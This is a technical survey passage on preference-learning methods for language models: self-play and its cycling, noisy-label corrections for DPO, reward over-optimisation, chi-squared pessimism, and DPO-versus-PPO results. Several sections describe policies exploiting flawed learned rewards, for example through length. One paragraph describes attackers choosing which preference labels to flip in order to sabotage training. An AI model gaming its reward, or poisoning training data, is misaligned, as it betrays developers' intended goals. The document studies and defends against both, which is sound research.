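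$$\max_q\,\mathcal P(q,\bar p)=\frac1T\,\max_q\sum_{t=1}^T\mathcal P(q,p_t)=\frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T}$$

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the best fixed choice over the 14 rounds is rock, which would have scored 1.26 in total, or 0.09 per round. The 54.5% figure comes from this score. Swamy and colleagues state the bound as $2\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$ because they add both players' shortfalls.

A no-regret algorithm is one for which $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$ shrinks to zero, so the average policy approaches a minimax winner. For Hedge with a suitable step size, a policy that takes $H$ actions per trajectory and has $|\mathcal A|$ options for each, the gap $2\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$ is at most

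$$8H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{T}}$$

With one action and three options, about 7,000 updates guarantee that no opponent beats the average policy more than 52.5% of the time. With 100 actions, the same guarantee takes about 70 million updates. Both figures assume that the learner sees every option's exact score in each round. If it sees only one comparison per round, the best opponent's advantage over a 50% win rate still shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of updates, but with larger constants.

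### What the guarantee leaves out

Self-play makes the same updates as two identical players, so it produces the same rock-paper-scissors table. It removes the second model and the risk that one player overpowers the other, but it doesn't stop the cycling. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism of SPO and shows that standard deep reinforcement-learning methods end up with poor final policies in Kuhn poker, a card game with only three cards.

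A developer could in principle deploy the average policy. Swamy and colleagues say that this doesn't require keeping a collection of policies, because a weighted average of policies is itself a policy. Their theory assumes that the policy class contains all such averages, but the class of policies a neural network can represent normally doesn't, and averaging the weights of several networks doesn't average their output probabilities. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) therefore calls the average impractical, because it would require storing and running every past language model. A system could avoid running all of them for each response by picking one stored model at random, but storing 1,000 checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model would still take about 16 TB.

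The practical version of SPO returns the policy that did best on validation data, not the average, and with cyclic preferences there may be no clear best. In the table above, each update improves on the policy just before it, but the run makes no overall progress. The policy at step 10 beats the one at step 6 about 65% of the time, and the policy at step 14 beats the one at step 10 about 75% of the time, but the policy at step 6 beats the one at step 14 about 61% of the time.

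This cycling doesn't happen when one policy clearly beats every other. Swamy and colleagues prove that Hedge's average then approaches the minimax winner at a rate of about $1/T$ rather than $1/\sqrt T$, and that the final policy also converges. If we added a fourth option that every rater preferred to rock, paper and scissors, their bound would put the probability of each of those three below 1% within 37 updates at $\eta=1$. How much the cycling matters therefore depends on how often the best responses to a prompt form a cycle, which nobody has measured for human raters.

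### SPO in simulated control

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO mainly on simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite and on a four-legged ant in another simulator. They again used programmed preferences and compared SPO with a continually retrained reward model, measuring rollout efficiency in environment steps. On these continuous-control tasks, both methods trained the policy with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that reuses past experience. Both policies used networks of the same size, and the researchers extensively tuned the reward model's learning rate and update rule.

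| Preferences | How the program judged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Higher true reward wins | SPO matched or beat the reward model |
| Noisy | As above, with some verdicts flipped at random | SPO matched the reward model in some environments and did noticeably worse in others |
| Non-Markovian | High total reward, but with a cap on the last quarter | SPO consistently learned the intended behaviour; the reward model often didn't |
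| Cyclic, three options | Votes of three groups with different preferences | SPO's average was close to the minimax winner; the reward model led to one fixed option |
| Cyclic, ant | Each direction loses to directions just ahead of it | SPO's policy kept circling |

In the experiment with consistent preferences, SPO used about 1 million queries to the judge, and the reward model used about 2.5 million. SPO compared each trajectory with a queue of 100 earlier ones, so its million queries correspond to roughly 10,000 trajectories. Both totals are over a thousand times the 700 human comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used for each robot task, so the result doesn't show that SPO would be practical with human raters.

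The reward model also lacked some common improvements. It learned from comparisons of whole trajectories, although earlier work on such tasks often compared short clips. Clips helped in some environments and hurt in others. The researchers also left out ensembles of reward models, saying they wanted to study the basic difference between the methods.

The noisy experiment shows parity at best, which doesn't support the opening figure's caption that SPO is more robust to noisy preferences than earlier methods. Noise directly affects SPO's rewards. Suppose the program flips 20% of verdicts, and two trajectories truly beat 60 and 70 of the 100 in the queue. They would be credited with 56 and 62 wins on average, each with a standard deviation of 4, so chance would often hide the difference or even reverse it. A reward model can average over many more comparisons, and Swamy and colleagues suggest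 that an updated preference model might give SPO the same benefit.

In the non-Markovian experiment, the policy had to earn as much reward as possible without exceeding a cap in the last quarter of the trajectory. If the cap is 100 points, for example, a policy that earns at a steady pace can get at most 400. To get more, it has to earn faster early on and then slow down. SPO consistently exceeded the steady-pace maximum, while policies trained with a reward model often struggled to do so.

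This is good evidence against the reward model in the experiment, but not against reward models in general. That model scored one state and action at a time, so it couldn't easily represent a rule about the total in the last quarter. A reward model that scored the whole trajectory could, and reward models for language usually work in a similar way, by scoring a complete response.

The first cyclic experiment had only three options, so the researchers could calculate the minimax winner. They trained for 50 million steps and reported how often each method chose each option over the entire run, which is the average that the theorem covers. SPO came close to the right mixture for a range of group sizes. The policy trained with the reward model settled on a single option. Updating the reward model more often made training unstable, although it might have helped in theory.

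The ant experiment shows the cycling directly. The program preferred ants that ended an episode far from the centre and slightly ahead, in angle, of the ants they were compared with. By symmetry, the minimax winner should spread its final positions evenly around the centre. In all ten runs, the ant's final position repeatedly circled the centre at about the preferred distance over millions of steps. Swamy and colleagues describe this as matching the minimax winner on average. We would also expect this cycling from the rock-paper-scissors example, since each policy gains by moving just ahead of its recent predecessors.

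### Making the final policy settle

One remedy is to keep the policy close to a fixed reference policy, which *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) does by adding a KL penalty for each player to the preference game. The penalised game has a unique equilibrium, in which both policies are the same (*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, 2026). The 2023 paper's algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a mixture of itself and the initial policy. The paper proves that the final policy reaches this equilibrium if the policy is a table of probabilities.

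We can see the effect in rock-paper-scissors by adding a pull of strength $\alpha$ towards the reference policy:

$$p_{t+1}(i)\;\propto\;\Big(p_t(i)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)^{\eta\alpha}\;e^{\eta\,r_t(i)}\Big)^{1/(1+\eta\alpha)}$$

With $\eta=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and a uniform reference policy, the same starting point leads to 33% rock, 32% paper and 35% scissors by step 10. Without the pull, it leads to 14% rock, 10% paper and 76% scissors.

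The policy converges to the minimax winner here only because the reference policy already is that winner. If the reference policy is instead 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, training settles at about 40%, 36% and 24%, and an opponent who always plays paper wins 58% of the time. A weaker pull toward the reference policy would reduce this bias but slow convergence or allow the cycling to return.

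To deal with the bias, Wang and colleagues train until the policy settles, make that policy the new anchor (which they call a magnet), and train again. They prove that the sequence of anchors converges to an equilibrium of the original game, which has no penalty. In the biased example, each new anchor removes about a third of the remaining distance to that equilibrium, so around ten of them would remove 98%.

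Another remedy is to use extragradient methods, which take a trial step, measure the scores there, and then use those scores to update the original policy. From the 50–25–25 start, the trial step leads to 49–32–19, where rock scores −0.12, paper 0.30 and scissors −0.18. Applying these scores to the original policy gives 45–34–21. This reduces the distance from equilibrium from 0.057 to 0.045, whereas the ordinary update would have raised it to 0.072. However, each update requires a second set of samples and comparisons.

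Optimistic methods avoid the need for the second set by predicting the next scores from the last two rounds. The SPO paper suggests this in a footnote as a simple way to make the final policy converge. The policy does eventually converge, but *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) reports a proof that this can take arbitrarily long in some games. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves that in harmonic games, which include rock-paper-scissors, the distance to equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per step under mild conditions. The result also covers an extragradient version.

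### From probability tables to networks

Most of these proofs let the algorithm set each option's probability directly. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, study policies whose probabilities depend on shared weights, as in a neural network. They start with plain self-play under a KL penalty, which turns out to be equivalent to online IPO on pairs labelled by a judge. They prove that its final policy converges if

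$$\beta m\ge G^2$$

Here $\beta$ is the penalty strength, $G$ is an upper bound on how fast the policy can change as its weights change, and $m$ measures how steep the objective is when the policy is far from equilibrium. A weak penalty or a very sensitive network can violate the condition. The researchers don't know whether training then becomes unstable or only the proof fails.

Their remedy is to add a second anchor, a recent version of the policy itself. This makes each stage of training more stable without tying the final policy more closely to the original reference. The practical version, Nash Prox, uses a slowly updated average of past weights as the second anchor. This requires an extra copy of the model alongside the single policy that self-play trains, but the copy only supplies log-probabilities, so it takes much less memory than training a second policy.

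Tiapkin and colleagues first tested small networks on artificial games with cyclic preferences. On average over 25 runs, Nash Prox got closer to equilibrium than online IPO, Nash-MD and the extragradient method EGPO. The other three sometimes moved further from equilibrium during training. Online DPO, trained on labels from the same preferences, diverged.

The differences were much smaller on a language model. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on example answers and then trained it with each method, using a 2-billion-parameter judge to compare samples from the policy. A separate 27-billion-parameter model judged the results.

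| Nash Prox against | Nash Prox win rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 94.3% |
| Online IPO | 56.3% |
| Online DPO with the same judge | 53.4% |

The 99.9% confidence intervals are narrower than ±2 percentage points. Online DPO also beat online IPO, with a win rate of 52.8%, even though online DPO isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium and diverged in the artificial games. This suggests that cycles had little effect on this task, or at least that other differences between the methods mattered more. The comparison leaves out Nash-MD and EGPO because the available implementations would have taken an estimated 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

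### Does cycling show up in language models?

Like SPO, Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) rewards a response by its win rate against the current policy's samples, and it has a similar guarantee for the average policy. Its practical version trains with the DPO loss for a few rounds and keeps a single checkpoint. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented it on two open models in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. In each round, the policy wrote five responses per prompt, GPT-4o scored these and one of its own, and training used pairs with a large difference in score. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark.

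| Model and opponent | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o | 31.7% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 45.3% |
| Mistral 7B against GPT-4o | 6.8% | 9.9% | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Mistral 7B against an older GPT-4 | 18.4% | 33.6% | 38.7% | 38.2% |

The steady gains against GPT-4o are only weak evidence that the policy doesn't cycle. GPT-4o scored every response to a prompt from 0 to 6, so the training labels for each prompt couldn't contain a cycle, even though the theory behind DNO allows for cycles. Training also lasted only three rounds, and win rates against a fixed opponent can rise while the policy cycles in other respects. Comparing a model's checkpoints against each other would test for cycling more directly.

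It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from self-play. Removing GPT-4o's own responses from the candidates, and so from the training pairs, lowered the final result by 6 to 10 points, as did each of two other changes tested in separate runs. GPT-4o was also the teacher, the judge of the final results and one of the opponents. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once. Mistral's answers became more than five times as long, which the length adjustment may not fully correct for.

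Self-play on language models can also break down when the judge confidently prefers one of two responses that mean the same thing, according to *S-SPPO* (2026). If the true preference is 50–50 but the judge gives the first response a 95% chance, SPO's reward treats a trivial difference in wording as an almost certain win. Such pairs become more common as the policy's samples become more alike. The paper's remedy moves the judge's preference probabilities towards 50% when responses have similar meanings, and also discourages the model from representing different responses too similarly. The resulting model had a length-adjusted win rate of 47.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Neither an anchor nor a trial step removes the judge's error, because it would persist even if the policy had stopped changing.

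## Which route better withstands noisy labels and hard optimisation?

A reward model helps when a moderate share of the labels is wrong, but it can do great harm when almost half are wrong and it also labels the policy's new samples. Over-optimisation affects both routes. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the policy's quality also peaks and then falls as it moves away from the reference policy.

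### How random flips change the fit

Suppose that each recorded label has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being the opposite of what the rater chose, whatever the pair. If raters prefer a response with probability $p$, it wins in the dataset with probability

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon$$

If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped, the better response still wins more often as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, but the reward gaps implied by the labels shrink. With 30% of labels flipped, true gaps of 1, 2 and 3 points appear as 0.37, 0.63 and 0.76. Reward models and DPO fit the same regression, so with unlimited labels both would learn these smaller gaps. The effect resembles a stronger KL penalty, except that the largest gaps shrink the most.

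With few labels, the loss of information matters more. For an evenly matched pair, a label flipped with probability $\varepsilon$ carries $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ as much information about the reward gap as a clean one. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) finds the same factor in its bound for a noise-corrected form of DPO. The factor implies that about 6 times as many labels are needed when 30% are flipped, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

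### An experiment with flipped labels

Zhang and colleagues repeated their chatbot experiment after flipping 30% or 45% of the labels at random. The factor above implies that their 4,700 comparisons carried about as much information as 750 clean ones at 30% and 47 at 45%. Each win rate below is again the average of two win rates, one against the starting model's answers and one against the dataset's preferred answers.

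| Method | Win rate, 30% flips | Gain in true reward, 30% flips | Win rate, 45% flips | Gain in true reward, 45% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 49.1% | 0.66 | 37.6% | 0.14 |
| DPO with soft labels from the reward model | 59.6% | 1.13 | 39.9% | 0.21 |
| Iterative DPO with the reward model, round 1 | 40.9% | 0.30 | 19.3% | −1.21 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 44.2% | 0.39 | 12.8% | −1.51 |
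| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 54.4% | 0.82 | 11.3% | −1.50 |

With 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, but its lead fell to about five points, from more than nine without added flips. With 45% flipped, offline DPO barely improved on the starting model, winning 52% of comparisons against it. Iterative DPO made the policy far worse than the starting model, winning only 17% of comparisons.

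Zhang and colleagues blame the hard labels that iterative DPO takes from an inaccurate reward model. The same network labels every new pair, so its mistakes don't cancel out the way independent random flips in a stored dataset partly do. If flipped labels in its training data happen to make the reward model score curt answers higher, it will label the curtest of eight responses as the winner for every prompt and the least curt as the loser. The policy trained on these consistent labels will then produce even curter responses in its next batch of samples.

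With 45% of labels flipped, most of the damage came in the first round, so picking extremes from eight responses may matter more than repetition. With 30% flipped, further rounds helped, presumably because the reward model was right often enough. The published table doesn't show how much results varied across repeated runs. Labels flipped 45% of the time carry so little information that another random set of flips might have produced a reward model with harmless mistakes, so it is unclear how often the collapse would occur.

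Using the reward model only to supply soft labels for stored pairs produced the best policy at both noise levels. If the reward model gives one response a 52% chance of winning, a hard label treats that response as certain to win. At the start of training, when the implicit rewards are equal, the hard label gives the policy update a weight of $1-0.5=0.5$, while the soft label gives it a weight of $0.52-0.5=0.02$. Soft labels therefore do little harm when the reward model is unsure.

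Iterative training can also use soft labels. Zhang and colleagues report results for this combination only without added label flips, where soft labels raised the final win rate from 72.7% to 74.3%. In the same test, ranking the fresh samples by the policy's own implicit reward gave a win rate of 66.8%. Even without a separate reward model, fresh samples and repeated rounds therefore account for over a third of iterative DPO's lead over offline DPO.

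### Losses that allow for flips

Let $\mathcal L(w,l)$ be the DPO loss for a pair as recorded and $\mathcal L(l,w)$ the loss with the label reversed. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, minimises

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal L(w,l)+\varepsilon\,\mathcal L(l,w)$$

This stops the policy from becoming too confident. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the loss on a pair is smallest when the implicit reward gap is $\log 9\approx2.2$. Chowdhury and colleagues show that cDPO's loss is still biased, and propose robust DPO (rDPO) instead:

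$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal L(w,l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the DPO loss on clean labels. At 30% flips, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.75 and the reversed label a weight of −0.75. Zhang and colleagues group rDPO with methods that soften labels, but the negative weight does the opposite. The loss is the same as

$$\mathcal L(w,l)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,h$$

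where $h$ is the implicit reward gap between the recorded winner and loser. So rDPO adds a constant push to widen every recorded gap, including the wrong ones. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones, so the pushes favour the truth on average. But if a network can fit every label in a finite dataset, nothing in this loss stops the gaps from growing forever. The theory avoids this by limiting the size of the weights, and its error bound shrinks to zero only for log-linear policies.

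The same correction works for a reward model, with the learned reward gap in place of the implicit one. Chowdhury and colleagues tested both versions on film reviews, using GPT-2 Large as the policy and a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They flipped 40% of the labels. The table gives the average true reward of the final policies, where 1 is the most positive.

| Training | Clean labels | Noisy labels, ordinary loss | Noisy labels, softened | Noisy labels, unbiased correction |
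|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The correction clearly helped both routes. The comparison between them is less reliable because ordinary DPO's score fluctuated, from 0.93 after 200 steps to 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 600. The test also suited the correction unusually well, because the researchers knew the flip rate, applied it equally to every pair and kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment. They suggest choosing $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation when the rate is unknown.

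Zhang and colleagues set rDPO's assumed flip rate, $\varepsilon$, to 0.3 in all their runs. When they flipped 30% of the labels, rDPO's average win rate was 55.0%, about six points above DPO's. It did no better than DPO when they flipped 45%, and worse when they flipped none. They had chosen 0.3 to match the randomness of the simulated raters, but the Bradley-Terry model already allows for that randomness, and correcting for it again makes the policy overconfident.

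### Flips that are not random

Real raters probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore lets the chance of a flipped label vary by pair and trains a model to predict it. In its experiments, DPO and SimPO were the most sensitive to such flips, cDPO and rDPO did moderately well, and the paper's own method, FA-DPO, did best. The predicted flip probabilities were close to the true ones, but the flips were synthetic, and real mistakes may be harder to predict.

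A single correction for the whole dataset can be inadequate even when labels are flipped at random. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that as the flip rate rose to 30% on PKU-SafeRLHF, the performance of cDPO and rDPO declined noticeably, though more slowly than that of DPO. Its alternative limits how much a few pairs can dominate each training step and removes parts of the update that conflict with the current margins.

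An attacker trying to sabotage training would choose which labels to flip. When DPO trains a log-linear policy, flipping a label changes the gradient by $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' features, whatever the current weights, so the attacker can find the most damaging pairs in advance. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses this property to design trimmed losses, with worst-case bounds for an attacker who can flip a limited number of labels. The bounds include the bias that trimming introduces, but they apply only to log-linear policies.

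### Exploiting a learned reward

Even a reward model fitted to clean labels is wrong about some responses, and a policy that maximises its score will tend to find them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying for human labels. A fixed "gold" reward model played the part of the humans and labelled the comparisons used to train a second, proxy reward model. The researchers then optimised against the proxy and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

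$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The score peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level at $d=e^{a/b}$. A policy therefore loses everything it gained by the time its KL divergence is $e^2\approx7.4$ times the divergence at the peak. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, for example, quality improves until the divergence reaches about 7.4 and is back where it started at about 55. The proxy score can keep rising the whole time, so it gives no warning.

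### A similar curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in DPO, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ for each method. With no proxy score to plot, they plotted only quality against the policy's distance from the reference policy. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the human-written one.

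Win rates rose and then fell as the distance $d$ grew. With a weak penalty, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. The formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the data support the rise and fall but not that specific formula.

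DPO is vulnerable to errors in its implicit reward because its policy is the optimum for that reward. If the reward is too high for an unfamiliar response, that response becomes more likely even if it is never sampled during training. The labels may not correct such errors, and contradictory labels make this worse. Suppose one rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, another prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, and nobody has judged $y_3$. If the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too, even if it almost always answers $y_3$.

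Rafailov and colleagues also trained small networks on one comparison between two paths through a tree of choices. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths that the data didn't contain.

Developers can't tell from training statistics when to stop. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy predicted the win rate. A falling probability for the preferred responses isn't a clear warning either. When the reference policy has learned from those responses, their average log-ratio is approximately $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, so it has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference. In the experiments, win rates improved at first as the probability fell, and declined only later. Developers on both routes therefore need a separate measure of quality.

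### Length and other easy targets

Raters often favour longer answers, and both routes train on their labels. In DPO runs, length explained more of the variation in implicit reward for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more under a tight KL budget than a loose one. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy with limited room to change relies on simple features. A length penalty changed where quality peaked but didn't prevent the later decline, and may have made it worse, so length is only one of the features that a policy can exploit.

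Online scoring may not prevent exploitation. In Tsai and colleagues' self-play runs, Mistral's answers still grew more than fivefold in length. Some of the added length may have improved the answers, so the growth alone doesn't prove exploitation.

Training for better chat answers can also weaken other abilities. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of methods on Llama-3-8B, DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 6.2% to 18.2%, but the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 46.3% to 38.7%. With soft labels from a reward model, the scores were 19.3% and 43.3%. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern with smaller numbers. The average over six general benchmarks rose in all these cases, so the maths loss was narrow rather than part of a general decline.

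### Pessimism about unfamiliar responses

One remedy on the reward-model route is to train several reward models from different random starts and trust a response less when their scores for it vary widely. If three models score a familiar answer 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and an unfamiliar one −0.5, 0.2 and 3.0, both answers average close to 1. Using the lowest score gives 0.9 for the familiar answer and −0.5 for the unfamiliar one. Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that such ensembles help against over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues found in the same year that they reduce it without eliminating it. Models trained on the same labels can all make the same error, such as scoring long answers too highly, and then their similar scores are misleading.

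Pessimism generalises this idea from a few trained models to every reward that fits the labels reasonably well. An adversary chooses the reward that makes the policy look worst compared with the reference policy, and the policy tries to do well even so:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\mathcal D}(r)\Big\}$$

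Here $\mathcal L_{\mathcal D}(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the dataset. The adversary is penalised by $\lambda$ times the increase in this loss when it contradicts the labels, but it can lower the reward of responses that no label constrains without penalty. Training a policy against an adversarial reward network would bring back the instability of two-player training.

We can avoid the adversary if it is possible to swap the maximum and the minimum. For any fixed reward, the best policy has the closed form behind DPO, and the best value of the penalised reward is $\beta\log Z(x)$. Writing the reward in terms of that policy makes $Z(x)$ cancel, leaving one minimisation:

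$$\min_\pi\Big\{\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)-\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log\pi(y\mid x)]\Big\}$$

This method combines DPO with ordinary next-token training on the reference policy's responses. Several research groups proposed it in 2024. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) object that the method's guarantees require a convex policy class, which neural networks don't provide. They prove that without convexity the method can still over-optimise.

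### A stronger penalty

Their own solution is to work out how much damage an adversary could do and subtract it. Suppose that on the reference policy's responses, the learned reward $\hat r$ has a mean squared error of at most $s^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the worst reward that meets this condition gives the policy an average of

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-s\sqrt{C_\pi},\qquad C_\pi=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

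There is no need to train an adversary, because the formula already gives the adversary's best move. $C_\pi$ measures how well the reference policy's data cover the policy. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, it is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, so Huang and colleagues penalise that divergence.

The KL divergence grows too slowly for this purpose. If a policy raises a response's probability from one in a million to 50%, the KL divergence is about 6.2, so the usual penalty at $\beta=0.1$ is only 0.62, while $C_\pi$ is about 250,000. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the same $\beta$, the chi-squared penalty limits the increase in a response's probability to a factor of about 11, compared with about 22,000 under the KL penalty.

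Their algorithm, chi-squared preference optimisation ($\chi$PO), changes one term in DPO. It defines the implicit reward as

$$\beta\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

and clips very large reward gaps. The first term comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm comes from a KL penalty that Huang and colleagues keep because a pure chi-squared penalty can reduce a probability to exactly zero, where DPO's change of variables fails.

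An example adapted from the paper shows the difference. The dataset contains neither of two rare responses, one excellent and one bad, and the fitted reward scores the bad one higher. Both policies below use that reward and $\beta=0.1$.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward | DPO policy | $\chi$PO policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 93% |
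| Common and bad | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 4% |
| Rare and excellent | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Rare and bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 60% | 3% |

The DPO policy has a true reward of about 0.20, lower than the reference policy's 0.255, while $\chi$PO has 0.47. Raising DPO's $\beta$ to about 0.22 increases its reward to 0.42, so careful tuning removes much of the gap between DPO and $\chi$PO here. Huang and colleagues prove that this gap grows much larger as the rare responses become rarer, even with the best $\beta$.

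However, pessimism would have hurt if the fitted reward had been right about the rare responses. DPO would then have earned 0.80 and $\chi$PO only 0.50. If both cases are equally likely, the two methods earn about the same on average. $\chi$PO does better on average only when high scores for unfamiliar responses are more often wrong than right. This seems likely for language, since most unfamiliar text is bad, but it depends on how the reward model generalises.

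The general guarantee for $\chi$PO is that, against any comparison policy $\pi'$, it loses at most on the order of

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi'}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $R$ is the range of the true reward and $V$ limits the implicit reward gaps. Unlike with DPO, the data only have to cover the policy we want to match. The bound assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a policy class that contains the optimum, and a $\beta$ tuned to the unknown $C_{\pi'}$. Its constant is also large, as $e^{2R}$ is about 400 for a reward range of 3 points. For general preferences, including cycles, Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have this kind of guarantee.

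Two-stage RLHF can use the same chi-squared penalty, and Huang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for it without the factor $V$, so none of this favours the direct route.

### New labels on new samples

Penalties limit how far a policy can optimise a mistaken reward, but correcting the mistake requires new evidence. The reward-model route can use that evidence to refit the reward model, and the direct route can run DPO on newly labelled samples. Zhang and colleagues' iterative runs did not correct the reward model because they gave it no new labels.

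Even very noisy labels can reveal a serious mistake if enough of them test for it. Suppose the policy has adopted a style that raters would reject in 90% of comparisons with the old one. If 30% of labels are flipped, the new style still loses 66% of recorded comparisons, and about 40 labels put this result two standard errors from an even split. If 45% are flipped, it loses only 54%, and the same test takes about 625 labels. That is still far fewer than the 4,700 in the original dataset, because every label compares the policy's current style with its old one.

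## Which route wins in direct comparisons on language models?

DPO beat PPO in the first direct comparison on language models, in 2023, but methods that train on fresh samples have won most comparisons since. Those methods usually also had a reward model, so many of the results can't show whether the fresh samples or the reward model made the difference. The few experiments that vary only one of these suggest that fresh samples matter more, as long as they are judged accurately. These studies compare the quality of the final policies and provide little evidence about label or rollout efficiency.

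### The first comparison favoured DPO

Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, tested it against PPO on summarizing Reddit posts. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned copy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. With no randomness in sampling, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. Increasing the randomness hurt PPO much more than DPO. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%, even though PPO had trained on extra unlabeled Reddit posts.

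In a head-to-head test between the two policies, the winner depended on the judge and its instructions. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when told to look for a precise and concise summary, but only 47% when told to look just for the most important points. The researchers used the first prompt for their main results because GPT-4's judgments matched people's more closely with it.

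PPO's weak results may also be due to poor training. Rafailov and colleagues tested a PPO model from a public repository on dialogue and couldn't find a prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the base 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model without fine-tuning. A bad training run is a more likely explanation than a limit of the method. They used the best of 128 samples, as scored by a learned reward, as a rough substitute for well-trained PPO, and DPO performed about as well.

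Shi and colleagues attribute PPO's early defeat to a weak reward model, but that model was used in the experiment on film reviews, so it can't explain the results on summaries.

### Tuning changed the winner

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) repeated the comparison with carefully tuned PPO on Llama models, and PPO did better on both dialogue and programming. Most of PPO's improvement came from using large batches, rescaling the training signal within each batch, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained policy instead of staying frozen. Because PPO can win or lose depending on its settings, the 2023 result is not evidence that DPO is the better method.

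The programming results are weak evidence about learned reward models, though, because PPO's reward there came from running each program on test cases, which measures correctness almost perfectly. PPO also had fresh samples, which offline DPO lacked. Either advantage could have produced the win even if PPO's learning algorithm contributed nothing.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) separated some of these factors by changing the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts in turn, using Tulu 2 models with 13 billion parameters. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in general domains. Better preference data made a larger difference, raising scores for instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. A larger reward model added up to 5 points in maths but hardly anything elsewhere.

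The methods still differed in two ways, since PPO had both a reward model and fresh samples. Two other 2024 studies, by Tang and colleagues and by Tajwar and colleagues, compared online and offline training more generally. Tang's group tested whether the gap came from the data, the optimisation, the loss or the size of the model. Tajwar's group looked for the conditions under which a policy benefits from training on its own samples and from losses that lower the probability of the rejected response.

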